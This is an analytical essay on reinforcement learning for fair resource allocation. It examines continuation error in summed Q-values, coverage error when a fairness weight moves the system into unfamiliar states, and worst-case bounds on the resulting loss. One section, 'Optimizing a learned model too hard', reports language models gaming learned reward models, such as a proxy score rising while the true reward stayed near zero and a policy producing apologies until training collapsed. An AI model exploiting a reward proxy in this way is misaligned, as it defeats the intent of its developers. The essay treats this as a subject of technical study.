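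Each part of the model needs to assume the right future decisions, but a later result shows that this doesn't require Sarsa. Sarsa also has a drawback, because it learns the value of a policy that still makes random exploratory moves. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues analysed a form of Q-learning that finds the action with the highest combined value in the next state, then updates every part using that action. They proved that, when the values are stored in a table, each part converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. If the parts learn separately, the sum generally overestimates, and the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad even after unlimited training.

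The split method has the structure that works because it updates both U and F on the allocation that the full score selects. The proof doesn't strictly apply, since it covers tables of complete states, and Kumar and Yeoh use neural networks that take only each agent's observations as input. Still, the proof gives a reason, separate from the problem of unfamiliar states, to expect the split method to do better than the fixed one.

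Adding Q-values also requires comparable reward scales. Simpkins and Isbell tested a simulated rabbit that had to find food and avoid a wolf, with one part for each goal. When they multiplied the wolf part's rewards by ten, the system that summed Sarsa values settled at a lower score. Unlike with continuation error, the parts still predict the right future, but their sum gives one goal more importance than the designer meant, much as a badly chosen β would.

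The paper's alternative method learns which part should choose the action in each state, rather than adding the parts' values. It performed equally well whether the parts used Sarsa or Q-learning. This suggests that Q-learning's assumption that future actions will be the best ones for each part causes trouble only when the parts' values are added together.

### When every part waits for a better moment

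Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where the overestimate comes from. In their terms, each "advisor" sends Q-values for its own goal to an aggregator, which adds them. They call an advisor egocentric if its values assume that it will control all later actions. The combined estimate then contains the sum of each advisor's maximum, while the system can obtain at most the maximum of the sum:

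Σ_j max_a Q_j(s′, a) ≥ max_a Σ_j Q_j(s′, a).

The two sides are equal when one action is best for every advisor, and the left side is larger when the advisors disagree. If A and B each valued an empty job as though they were sure to get it and keep it, their values would add up to 20, but the job can never be worth more than 10 to the two of them combined.

The consequences can be worse than a misplaced switching point. In Laroche and colleagues' simplest example, a system can go to goal 1, go to goal 2, or stay where it is. Reaching either goal ends the episode. Suppose each goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going to goal 1 is worth 1 to the first advisor and 0 to the second, for a total of 1. Going to goal 2 also totals 1. Staying is worth 0.9 to each advisor, because each value is calculated as if the system will go to that advisor's goal on the next step. Staying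 therefore totals 1.8, more than going to either goal.

So the system stays. On the next step the state and values are the same, so it stays again. It never collects a reward, because it keeps choosing an option whose value depends on two futures that cannot both happen. The system gets stuck this way whenever γ exceeds both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). If the rewards are equal, that means any γ above 0.5.

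Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. They compare it to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good options, but point out that the cause is different. The system isn't facing a tie, so choosing randomly between equally good actions wouldn't get it unstuck. It can also move among similar states forever without reaching any goal.

A grid is a less artificial example. Three fruits lie in three directions, each two moves away, and the fourth direction is a wall. A step towards any fruit takes the system further from the other two, for a combined value of γ + 2γ³. Bumping into the wall leaves all the distances unchanged, for a combined value of 3γ². At γ = 0.9, the step is worth 2.36 and the bump 2.43, so the system walks into the wall indefinitely. At γ = 0.4, they are worth 0.53 and 0.48, so it goes to get a fruit.

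Laroche and colleagues ran a larger test in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man. The maze has 76 positions, about 37 fruits worth 1 point each and two randomly moving ghosts that take away 10 points per touch. Each possible fruit position and each ghost had its own advisor. With egocentric advisors and γ = 0.9, the agent went straight to the centre of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. It dodged the ghost well but scored barely better overall than a simple linear learner.

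They then kept γ at 0.9 and changed only the assumption about the future, so that each advisor valued the actions the aggregator would choose. With this change, which they call empathic planning, the scores became nearly optimal. This is a very clean test of continuation error because the maze, the rewards and the division into advisors stayed the same.

Egocentric advisors also did nearly as well as possible at γ = 0.4, and finished games about 20 turns sooner. Wrong assumptions about the future matter less with a short horizon, but distant rewards become harder to detect. When the researchers added noise to the reward signal, the egocentric version at low γ fell behind. Empathic planning beat it even with noise of 100 times the variance. An allocation system that needs to look far ahead can't remove continuation error by lowering γ without losing much of the reason for having a Q-value.

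Juozapaitis and colleagues found similar behaviour and measured the error in the estimates. On a small grid, a system with separately learned parts stood directly below a treasure and moved sideways into a wall until the episode ended. Stepping up would have collected the treasure and finished the episode. But the gold part added the value of gold bars elsewhere on the grid to every action that kept the episode going, and the treasure part's estimates still included collecting the treasure later.

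The grid was small enough to calculate the exact value of each part under the policy the system was following. The estimates from the separately learned parts stayed far from those values, while the error of the methods that learn about the system's actual decisions fell almost to zero.

### Where the comparison with fixed utility stops

In these failures every part has the same error, but in the fixed-utility method only the utility part has it. F learns from the deployed policy's decisions, so it is empathic in Laroche and colleagues' terms.

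The utility part's mistake is also milder than the egocentric one. The model learned at β = 0 from allocations that the central allocator chose for all agents together, so its estimates don't assume that A and B will both have the job. Its total of 10 describes a possible future, but one that won't happen under the deployed policy.

In the two-goal example, one accurate part is enough to keep the system from waiting forever. If the system never moved, an accurate estimate for goal 2 would be 0, because the system would never reach it. Staying would then be worth 0.9 in total, less than the 1 it would get by going to goal 1.

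A fixed utility model could still cause a standstill. Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors can't occur if no advisor ever rates an action as worse than losing a turn. Their example is resource scheduling, where each advisor handles the progress of one task. Fair allocation also schedules a resource, but a fairness component based on variance breaks the condition, because when all totals are equal, it rates giving anyone the job as worse than doing nothing.

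Suppose the job is empty, and taking and keeping it is worth 10 in utility but lowers long-run fairness by 1. The fixed model values waiting at 9 because it assumes that somebody will take the job on the next step. Waiting therefore seems to lose only 1 in utility, so for β above 0.50 the allocator leaves the job empty. It faces the same choice on every later step, so the job is never filled and the full 10 is lost. With accurate estimates, the allocator would fill the job at any β below about 0.91. The fixed model can therefore underestimate the utility lost by leaving the job empty, as well as overestimate the utility lost in handovers, even when F is accurate.

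Kumar and Yeoh's warm starts counteract this, but their past-discounting has the opposite effect. At the setting they use in the job environments, each idle step shrinks all totals by half a percent, which narrows the gaps between agents even when no one works. In Job, about 38 of 100 steps earned no reward under the fixed-utility method, compared with 11 under the split method. Underestimating the loss from waiting could explain part of that difference, but so could slow or badly timed movement on the grid. Logging how long the job stood empty while an agent was next to it would help distinguish these explanations.

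A half-accurate score can also go wrong when the fairness gain from a handover changes. So far this gain has been fixed at 1, but F learns from the deployed policy, so the gain depends on the system's behaviour. In the example of A and B, suppose each handover brings a single fairness reward of 1.9. If A would otherwise never leave, a handover is worth the full 1.9. If the agents already alternate, leaving now only brings the handovers forward by one step, and the gain is 1.9 − 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.81 × 1.9 − … = 1.

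When both estimates follow the deployed policy, the utility loss shrinks in the same proportion, from 1.00 to 0.53. The switching point is then β = 0.34 whether or not the agents are alternating. With a fixed utility model, the loss stays at 1.00, and the switching point is 0.34 while A keeps the job but 0.50 once the agents alternate.

Between those values, neither pattern can last. If A stays, F's learned value for a handover is 1.9, so the allocator moves A off the job. If the agents alternate, F's learned value for leaving sooner is only 1, so the allocator stops making handovers. Training can keep switching between the two patterns, and the finished system may depend on when training stopped.

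Real fairness rewards vary with the agents' totals, so the boundaries won't be as sharp as in this example. But the example predicts erratic results at intermediate β even when every state is familiar, and Kumar and Yeoh's runs of the fixed-utility method differed most from one another in that range. If the same thing happened in their runs, the gap between the scores for staying and leaving should keep changing sign late in training with the fixed model and stabilize with the split method.

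## Why are estimates worse in states that training seldom reached?

A fairness weight takes the system to states that were rare in training, and the utility model's estimates are worse there because it had few examples to learn from. Unlike continuation error, this *coverage error* would shrink if the same training had included more of those states. Continuation error would arise even if the deployed policy visited only familiar states.

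### Middle-sized agents in Matthew

Fairness can create unfamiliar states in Matthew, where agents grow and speed up as they collect resources. A policy that pursues only utility can increase it by continuing to favour the fast agents, so some agents reach the maximum size and the rest stay small. A fair policy spreads the resources, and most agents end up at intermediate sizes.

Kumar and Yeoh don't report the agents' sizes, but the agents' totals roughly indicate them, since each resource adds 1. With the joint method at β = 0.2, agents ended with 14.0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.2, and the worst-off agent had 3.6. With the split method at β = 0.5, the standard deviation was only about 1.1. A utility model trained at β = 0 would probably have been trained on totals even more spread out than those from the joint method at β = 0.2.

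Suppose a resource is worth 2 to an agent of size 1 and 12 to an agent of size 5, counting later gains, and training contained only these two sizes. The linear model that fits both values is

value = 2.5 × size − 0.5,

which predicts 7 at size 3. If most of the advantage of growing comes early, the true value there could be 10, and the model is 3 too low. If an agent outruns its rivals only near full size, the true value could be 4, and the same model is 3 too high. The data from sizes 1 and 5 can't distinguish these cases, and a test under the utility-only policy would find no error at all.

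Suppose the model's estimate of the value of giving a middle-sized agent the resource is 3 too low. The error cancels if the model also undervalues the null action by 3. But if it values the null action correctly, it underestimates the benefit of giving that agent the resource by 3, and the resource may go to a large agent instead. The system then moves back towards the sizes that training covered, which counteracts the fairness term.

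A neural network can fit a curve, unlike a linear model, but without data at size 3, training never compares its estimate there with the true value. In Matthew, there would be some data at size 3, because an agent that grows from 1 to 5 passes through 3. But a few examples may not help much. If 1% of the training examples come from size 3 and the rest are split equally between sizes 1 and 5, the least-squares line predicts 7.03 at size 3. If half come from size 3, it predicts 8.5 there, but is then 1.5 too high at sizes 1 and 5.

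Training minimizes the average error over its examples, so rare states have little influence on the result. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this training mismatch. They argue that even with enough data, estimates can be poor if the policy now in use visits states at different frequencies from those in the data.

Middle-sized agents also had different rivals in training. An agent growing past size 3 had mostly small rivals and a few very large ones, whereas under a fair policy it has nine rivals of about its own size. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) found that a Q-function gave new combinations of objects values similar to those of familiar states, which the paper takes as a sign of memorizing. In Matthew, a middle-sized agent among rivals of similar size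 would then get roughly the value of some agent from training, whether or not the two situations are comparable.

The training environment could not produce some of the combinations in that study, so more exploration couldn't have helped. In Matthew, random exploration can reach the missing states but seldom does, because equal sizes require a long run of fair allocations. If random exploration made a fair allocation 5% of the time, ten in a row would occur about once in ten trillion attempts. Training that begins with almost random decisions would produce more middle-sized agents early on, but the network may lose what it learned from them as utility-only data accumulate, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

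### When the same observation means something else

A model's estimate can also be wrong for an input it received thousands of times in training. In Job, agents see only the squares next to them, so an agent just west of the vacant job can't see a rival just east of it, although both are one move from the job.

Suppose heading for the vacant job is worth 10 without such a rival and 4 with one. If a rival was there in 10% of training cases, the correct estimate for this observation is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. A fairness weight makes handovers routine, so more agents wait near the job. If a rival is now there in 60% of cases, the correct estimate is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. The network still predicts 9.4 because its input is the same.

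In terms of the full state, this is a coverage error, because contested vacancies went from rare to common. But a check for unusual inputs would miss it, because the model's input is ordinary. More training at β = 0 wouldn't help either, since 9.4 is the correct average under that policy.

*Reinforcement Learning*, an older survey of the field, gives the general reason. If observations leave out part of the state, the probability of moving from one observation to another depends on the policy, so a new policy changes that probability even though the environment's rules stay the same.

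Researchers call this ambiguity aliasing. In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) define it using beliefs, the probabilities that an agent's full history gives to each possible state. Aliasing occurs when the agent has the same summary for two histories that imply different beliefs. They derived error bounds for two learners, one that estimates the value of actions from the summary alone and one that also receives the true state during training. Only the first learner's bound contains error terms from aliasing.

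That result concerns a model evaluated under the same policy that generated its data. A utility model that relies on local observations may therefore have been inaccurate at β = 0, before the fairness weight changed the error. Retraining would only partly fix the problem. In the example, it would move the split method's utility estimate to the new average of 6.4, which is still 3.6 too low without a rival and 2.4 too high with one.

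The error is especially likely with several agents, because each agent's expected return depends on what the others do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that this return can change when other agents update their policies, even if the agent's own policy and the environment stay fixed. Kumar and Yeoh's agents are exposed to this because they ignore one another's actions. Kumar and Yeoh chose this simplification because exploring all joint states would be infeasible.

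Hedman, Tessera and colleagues (2026) argue in *CODA* that wider data alone can't solve the problem for agents that learn together from a fixed dataset. In the methods they criticize, each agent learns the best response to its teammates' recorded actions. Even if the dataset contains every course of events the current policies could produce, each agent still adapts to how its teammates acted when the data was recorded rather than how they act now, so the agents can settle on incompatible behaviour.

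A central allocator prevents the most obvious conflicts, such as two agents claiming the same resource. But it can't correct the score of 9.4, because it receives each agent's score as a single number, with no indication of what the agent assumed about its rivals.

### How the allocator selects overestimates

An allocator that picks the highest estimates tends to pick overestimates, even when the errors average zero across all options. Suppose one resource can go to any of five agents and the true gain is the same for each. The model's estimates of that gain have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Because the true gains are equal, the allocator picks the agent with the largest error, which averages about 1.16σ. With ten agents, as in Matthew, the largest error averages 1.54σ. If three identical resources go to three of the ten, the chosen agents'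 gains are overestimated by about 1.07σ on average.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. Someone who picks the option with the highest uncertain estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased.

The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better than the others. Smith and Winkler's example has three options, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, the average shortfall is 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by 1 and 0.21 when they differ by 2. The original paper reported only 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, so the shortfall shrinks much more slowly with the gap between options than the paper suggested.

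The curse therefore does the most damage when options nearly tie, and a fairness weight produces such near-ties. As β rises, an option that was clearly worse on utility catches up with the best one. Around the value of β where the system's behaviour switches, the two have nearly equal scores, so a modest error in the utility estimate can change which one the system chooses.

The figure of 1.16σ is for independent errors, but errors are unlikely to be independent when the same network scores similar agents. An error shared by all five agents shifts their estimates equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. If shared error makes up three-quarters of each estimate's error variance, the expected overestimate due to selection falls by half, to 0.58σ.

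Options also differ in how well training covered them. Suppose two options are equally good, but the estimation error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the familiar one and 2 for the unfamiliar one. The allocator picks each half the time. On average, the familiar option's estimate is 0.10 too high when it is picked, and the unfamiliar option's is 1.55 too high. Selection therefore concentrates overestimates in the states and actions with the least training data.

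### Evidence from fixed datasets

Coverage error is a central problem in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed dataset and can't try new actions. Fujimoto and colleagues use the term *extrapolation error* for the model assigning unrealistic values to state-action pairs missing from the data.

They demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. In one experiment, two agents learned from identical data for a million steps, but only one controlled the robot. The other agent performed much worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while those of the agent in control stayed stable.

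The value estimates were still very unstable when the data was more varied, having come from an agent whose actions included heavy random noise. With data from an expert, the learner soon began to choose actions that the expert hadn't taken, because it overestimated their value.

When the agent in control overrated an action, it could try the action, get a worse result than estimated and lower the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation error, which isn't necessarily positive at first, turns into persistent overestimation when the learner keeps choosing the actions with the highest estimated values and can't collect data to correct those estimates.

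Kumar and Yeoh's utility model guided allocations during its own training at β = 0, so training could correct overestimates that changed decisions made on utility alone. Suppose an option is worth 5 in a state where the best option is worth 10. If the model rated it at 12, the allocator would choose it and training would correct the estimate. If the model rated it at 8, the allocator would choose it only during random exploration, so the error could last much longer. Once a fairness term makes the option competitive, that 3-point overestimate can change the decision.

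The Hopper results overstate the danger for a frozen utility model in one respect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how a single overestimate spreads in offline Q-learning. Each update uses the highest-valued next action, so it selects overestimated values and passes them back to earlier states. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that errors tend to be larger for unfamiliar actions and accumulate over successive updates. A frozen utility model is no longer updated, so its existing errors remain but can't grow in this way.

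*Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) treats overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions as the usual case. But its method assumes that a Q-function can generalize well to points between or close to the training data. Size 3 is such a point because it lies between sizes 1 and 5. In the linear example, the estimate at size 3 can still be far off, but it has to stay within the range of the known values, while an estimate beyond size 5 can fall outside that range.

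*Beyond Penalization* (2026) found that unfamiliar actions don't all receive high values. The researchers sampled 10,000 states from a dataset, let the learned policy choose an action in each, and classified the actions as familiar, unfamiliar but beneficial, or unfamiliar and harmful. The beneficial group had clearly higher Q-values, while the harmful group's were mostly near the bottom of the range. The method's selective regularization during training may have caused part of this separation, and high Q-values don't prove that the actions were good.

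Most of these studies concern unfamiliar actions. An allocation system usually has the same few actions at any β, such as taking or leaving a resource, but the states in which it has to evaluate them change. The 2025 study of new object combinations is closer to this situation, and its Q-function was insensitive to the change rather than greatly overestimating values.

### Optimizing a learned model too hard

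A similar problem arises in training language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Like a fixed utility model, the reward model is no longer being trained, but its scores still guide decisions.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this adjustment goes further. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its preference labels, optimized a language model against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

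One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They measured how far this moves the policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

gold score = d(a − b·d),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting point at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues had settled on this formula using n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted a later experiment with n up to 60,000.

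They attribute the two constants largely to different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, much like the optimiser's curse. If true quality and noise are independent and normal with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is noise, but quality still improves. Such noise therefore doesn't explain the decline in the gold score, which they attribute mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

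Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the amount of training data matters. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once log M is the smaller term, moving the policy further brings no more real gain, and extra data helps only slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by just 40%.

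The formula fits the peak scores well, but the experiments support slow, roughly logarithmic growth more firmly than they support the square root. For the smallest proxy with noise-free preferences, the formula explains 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explains 99.0%. With noisy preferences, log M fits that proxy's scores slightly better than the formula does.

Other recent experiments show that a score can fail to track what it should measure. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls while the true reward stayed near zero. This proxy measured surface features of the answers, so the failure came from a poor target and doesn't demonstrate coverage error. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an error in a learned reward model, which had come to give high scores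 to answers containing apologies. The language model kept producing apologies until training collapsed.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) used an example with only five possible outputs, so that everything could be calculated exactly. One proxy scored two rare, bad outputs too highly. Optimizing against it first raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40 as the optimization pressure increased. Another proxy made its largest error on an output that was already common. Optimizing against that one could reduce the true reward to about 0.04, even with a method that limited how far the policy could change. The harm therefore depends on where the proxy's errors are as well as on how far the policy moves.

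Accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't show how accurate a model is in states that training seldom reached. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy is optimized against them. Similarly, the better of two utility models at β = 0 may not be the better one at β = 0.5.

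### What changes when fairness moves the policy

In these language-model experiments, the policy shifts because it is optimizing the flawed reward model. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this shift as an exponential tilt. When the training objective includes a KL penalty, optimization multiplies each output's old probability by exp(r/τ), up to a common factor, where r is the reward model's score and τ is a constant that is larger when the penalty is stronger. If two outputs are equally good but the model overrates one by 2τ, the overestimate alone multiplies its probability relative to the other's by e², or about 7.4.

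A fairness weight has a different effect. To compare the two, suppose the allocator picks options at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ). Raising the weight from 0 to β then multiplies an option's probability by

exp(β(F − U)/τ),

again up to a common factor. The system moves towards options with high fairness estimates and away from those with high utility estimates. An option that U overrates by 2τ is 7.4 times as likely as an equally good rival at β = 0, but only e, or 2.7, times as likely at β = 0.5.

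Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward signal, which increases the KL divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold score. A shift caused by the fairness weight is partly of this kind. An operator therefore can't use their curve to predict utility after a given change in the policy, because the curve describes movement in the direction that the flawed model rewards.

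The allocator still selects overestimates within the states it now visits, but less strongly. Return to the five equally useful options, and let their fairness estimates vary independently of the utility errors with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option's utility is then overrated by

1.16 × (1 − β)σ² / √((1 − β)²σ² + β²)

on average. The next table compares utility errors that stay the same size with errors that grow as the states become less familiar.

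| β | Overestimate if σ stays at 1 | Overestimate if σ rises to 2, then 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 1.10 |

The values of σ are invented, but if errors grow as states become less familiar, the overestimate can be largest at intermediate β, where the fixed-utility method underperformed. In the reward-model case, by contrast, stronger optimization always gives the flawed score more influence.

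The direction of the error is also harder to predict. A reward model's score for the optimized policy will usually be too high, because the policy was optimized for high scores. A fairness term leads to states that improve fairness, where the utility model's estimates may be too high or too low. In the examples above, the estimate was 3 too low for the middle-sized agent and 3 too high for the contested job. A system with both errors could have an average error of zero and still misallocate resources.

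Errors that consistently favour or penalize the agents who are behind would have much the same effect as changing β. If the model overrated these agents, the system would become more equal and lose utility. If it underrated them, the system would gain utility and become less equal. But in Matthew, the fixed-utility method had less utility and more variance than the split method at the same β, so a consistent bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Coverage error could produce this result if it varied from state to state and sent resources to agents who neither made the best use of them nor needed them most.

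## How much damage can a given fairness weight do?

We need only a few numbers to bound each link between a fairness weight β and a loss of performance. From these bounds we can calculate the largest loss a given β could cause, though the actual loss is usually far smaller.

### How β changes decisions

In any one state, the allocator compares a finite list of feasible allocations. Write U(A) and F(A) for the agents' summed utility and fairness estimates under allocation A. With η = β/(1 − β), the allocator picks the highest U(A) + ηF(A), so each allocation's score is a straight line in η, and fairer allocations have steeper lines. Allocation B overtakes A at

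η = (U(A) − U(B)) / (F(B) − F(A)).

Here is an example with four allocations.

| Allocation | U | F | Chosen when β is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −6 | below 0.33 |
| B | 8 | −2 | between 0.33 and 0.71 |
| C | 5 | −1.5 | never |
| D | 3 | 0 | above 0.71 |

Raising β from 0.32 to 0.34 lowers utility by 2 units in this state, but raising it from 0.35 to 0.70 changes nothing. A whole system can change more gradually because its states have different thresholds. A weighted sum can also miss compromises such as C, which is fairer than B and more useful than D but isn't chosen at any β.

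The shortest proof of Kumar and Yeoh's one-step result, that with exact estimates a higher β never makes the chosen allocation less fair, is in their work on GIFF. Let A₁ be the best allocation at η₁ and A₂ the best at a larger η₂. Then

U(A₁) + η₁F(A₁) ≥ U(A₂) + η₁F(A₂),

U(A₂) + η₂F(A₂) ≥ U(A₁) + η₂F(A₁).

Adding the two lines cancels U and leaves (η₂ − η₁)(F(A₂) − F(A₁)) ≥ 0, so F(A₂) is at least F(A₁). It then follows from the first line that U(A₂) is at most U(A₁). They state in their theorem that a higher β "always improves" the one-step fairness gain. This is slightly too strong, because nothing changes as β moves between thresholds.

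The proof holds even if U is wrong. If F is exact, a wrong utility model moves the thresholds but leaves the one-step fairness guarantee intact. For example, if the model overrates A by 3, the switch from A to B comes at β = 0.56 instead of 0.33, but B is still the fairer choice. The utility guarantee, however, then holds only for the model's estimates. If F is wrong too, the fairness guarantee also holds only for estimates.

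Long horizons are a bigger obstacle. With γ above 0, U(A) and F(A) include the results of later decisions, which depend on β. U(A₁) then has different values in the two lines, so the terms no longer cancel. A one-step guarantee also doesn't extend to the total. Suppose one allocation gains no fairness now but makes a gain of 5 possible on the next step, while another gains 1 now and then loses 3. A higher β can make a short-sighted allocator switch from the first to the second, which raises this step's gain by 1 but lowers the two-step total from 5 to −2.

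The argument does work over long horizons if we compare whole policies and let U and F be each policy's discounted total utility and fairness from the start. A system that found the best policy for every β would never lose total fairness as β rose. But a system with a fixed utility model isn't guaranteed to find that policy, so we can't use the theorem to predict how it will behave as β changes.

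### How changed decisions move the system

Next we need the distance between the old and new state distributions. The usual measure is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in visiting frequency. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple argument about a policy that departs from an old one with probability α at every step. The chance that it hasn't yet departed by step t is (1 − α)ᵗ, and until it departs, the states have the same distribution as before. The distance at step t is therefore at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. Averaging over time with the discount weights gives

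distance ≤ γα/(1 − γ(1 − α)) ≤ γα/(1 − γ).

With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.95, the tighter bound is 0.28 and the simpler one is 0.38. Changing one decision in fifty could therefore move more than a quarter of the discounted visits.

Achiam and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved the simpler bound under a weaker condition. They let α be the average disagreement between the policies over the states the old policy visits, so the policies may disagree often in some states and never in others. (Their result uses the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance.) For an allocator that always picks the highest score, α is the discounted share of the old policy's visits at which the new rule would choose differently. An operator can calculate it before deployment by applying the new rule to states the old policy visited.

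Their bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the old and new policies disagree in a single state, which the old policy always passes through at step 18, and the disagreement sends the new policy into states the old one never visits. With γ = 0.95, the state where they disagree has a discounted weight of 0.05 × 0.95¹⁸, so α is about 0.02. From step 19 onwards, the new policy visits only new states, and those visits have a total weight of 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38, which equals the bound.

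At the other extreme, each decision affects only the next state. A 2% change in decisions then changes at most 2% of the states at any step, and the discounted distance is at most γα = 0.019, a twentieth of the worst case. How long decisions keep affecting the state can therefore matter more than α. *ACPO* (2023) uses this to maximize average reward without discounting, where the factor 1/(1 − γ) has no finite value. It instead bounds the drift with eigenvalues of the transition matrix, which reflect how quickly the influence of earlier states fades.

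Fairness makes a system's state depend on older rewards through the agents' accumulated totals. At Kumar and Yeoh's usual past-discount of 0.995, a reward takes 138 steps to lose half its weight, which is longer than an episode of Job or JobAlloc. An early allocation therefore still affects the state at the end. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes this as a basic difficulty of long horizons, where small early deviations can propagate and grow.

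The bound is uninformative once it exceeds 1, which happens when 5.3% of decisions differ at γ = 0.95 and when only 1.0% differ at γ = 0.99. A joint allocation counts as different if any agent's part of it changes. If each of ten agents independently received a different action 2% of the time, 18% of joint allocations would differ. For a system like Matthew, even a mild fairness weight could therefore make α large enough that the bound is uninformative.

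### How new states multiply the error

Let e(s) be the size of the model's error in state s, and let d₀ and d₁ be the old and new state distributions. The new average error is

Σ d₁(s)e(s) = Σ [d₁(s)/d₀(s)] · d₀(s)e(s),

which is at most the largest ratio d₁(s)/d₀(s) times the old average error. This ratio appears throughout the theory. Kakade and Langford describe it as a mismatch between two distributions, and a common name in later work is the *concentrability coefficient*.

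Suppose the error is 3 in some rare states and 0.1 everywhere else. If the rare states account for 2% of visits in training, the average error is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.158, and the model looks accurate. If a fairness weight raises their share to 50%, the average error becomes 1.55, almost ten times as large. The largest ratio of new to old visit frequency is 50% / 2% = 25, so the bound is 25 × 0.158 = 3.95. This is higher than the actual error because some of the original error came from the other states, which are now visited less often.

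If an operator knows how large the error can get, the total variation distance gives another bound on the average error, which can rise by at most the distance times the gap between the largest and smallest errors. In the example, the distance is 0.48 and the gap is 2.9, so the bound is 1.39, exactly the rise that occurred. With the distance of 0.38 from the previous step, the average could reach 1.26. But a test on old data may miss the largest error if it occurs in a state that is missing from the data.

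When the new policy visits a state that training never reached, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound, even if the total variation distance is small. If 1% of visits go to such a state and the error there is 1,000, those visits add 10 to the average error.

Starting training from many states limits the ratio. Kakade and Langford point out that a state's discounted visiting frequency is at least 1 − γ times the probability of starting there. With γ = 0.95, starting a tenth of episodes in a state guarantees it at least 0.5% of discounted visits. Even if the deployed policy spent half its time there, the ratio for that state would be at most 100, which is a weak but finite bound.

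The ratio bound also assumes that e(s) stays the same when β changes, which is true only if we keep comparing the model with the same correct values. Continuation error breaks this assumption, so the error can grow even where the ratio is 1. The ratio therefore limits only the part of the error that the model already had under the utility-only policy.

### How errors cost performance

Singh and Yee published the standard result on this last link in 1994, and *Reinforcement Learning* contains a short proof. If every estimate is within e of the correct Q-value under the best policy, a system that always picks the highest estimate loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) compared with that policy. Each choice loses at most 2e, because the errors can at most underrate the best allocation by e and overrate a worse one by e. In the worst case this loss recurs at every step, so it is multiplied by the effective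 horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

For the score (1 − β)U + βF, the combined error is at most (1 − β)e_U + βe_F, so

loss ≤ 2[(1 − β)e_U + βe_F]/(1 − γ).

Here e_U and e_F are the largest errors in the utility and fairness estimates, and the loss is measured in the combined objective at that β. The correct values are those of the best policy for that β, so even a utility model that is exact for the utility-only policy can have a large e_U. The estimates are also totals for complete allocations, so if ten agents' utility estimates are each off by 1, the total can be off by 10.

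The formula uses the largest error in any state, even one the system never visits. Another result from Kakade and Langford, the performance-difference lemma, allows an average instead. The lemma compares two policies along the states that one of them visits. At each step, the other policy's Q-values show how much better or worse the action taken is than the one the other policy would take. The discounted sum of these differences equals the difference in total reward between the two policies. So e can be the average, over the states the deployed policy visits, of the largest error among the allocations available in each state.

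Suppose the error figures in the last example are averages of this kind. At β = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, with an exact fairness estimate, an average error of 0.158 allows a loss of 3.2, and one of 1.55 allows a loss of 31. A system that earns at most 1 per step has a discounted utility of at most 20, which counts for at most 10 at this β. The bound of 31 therefore doesn't rule out even a total loss of utility.

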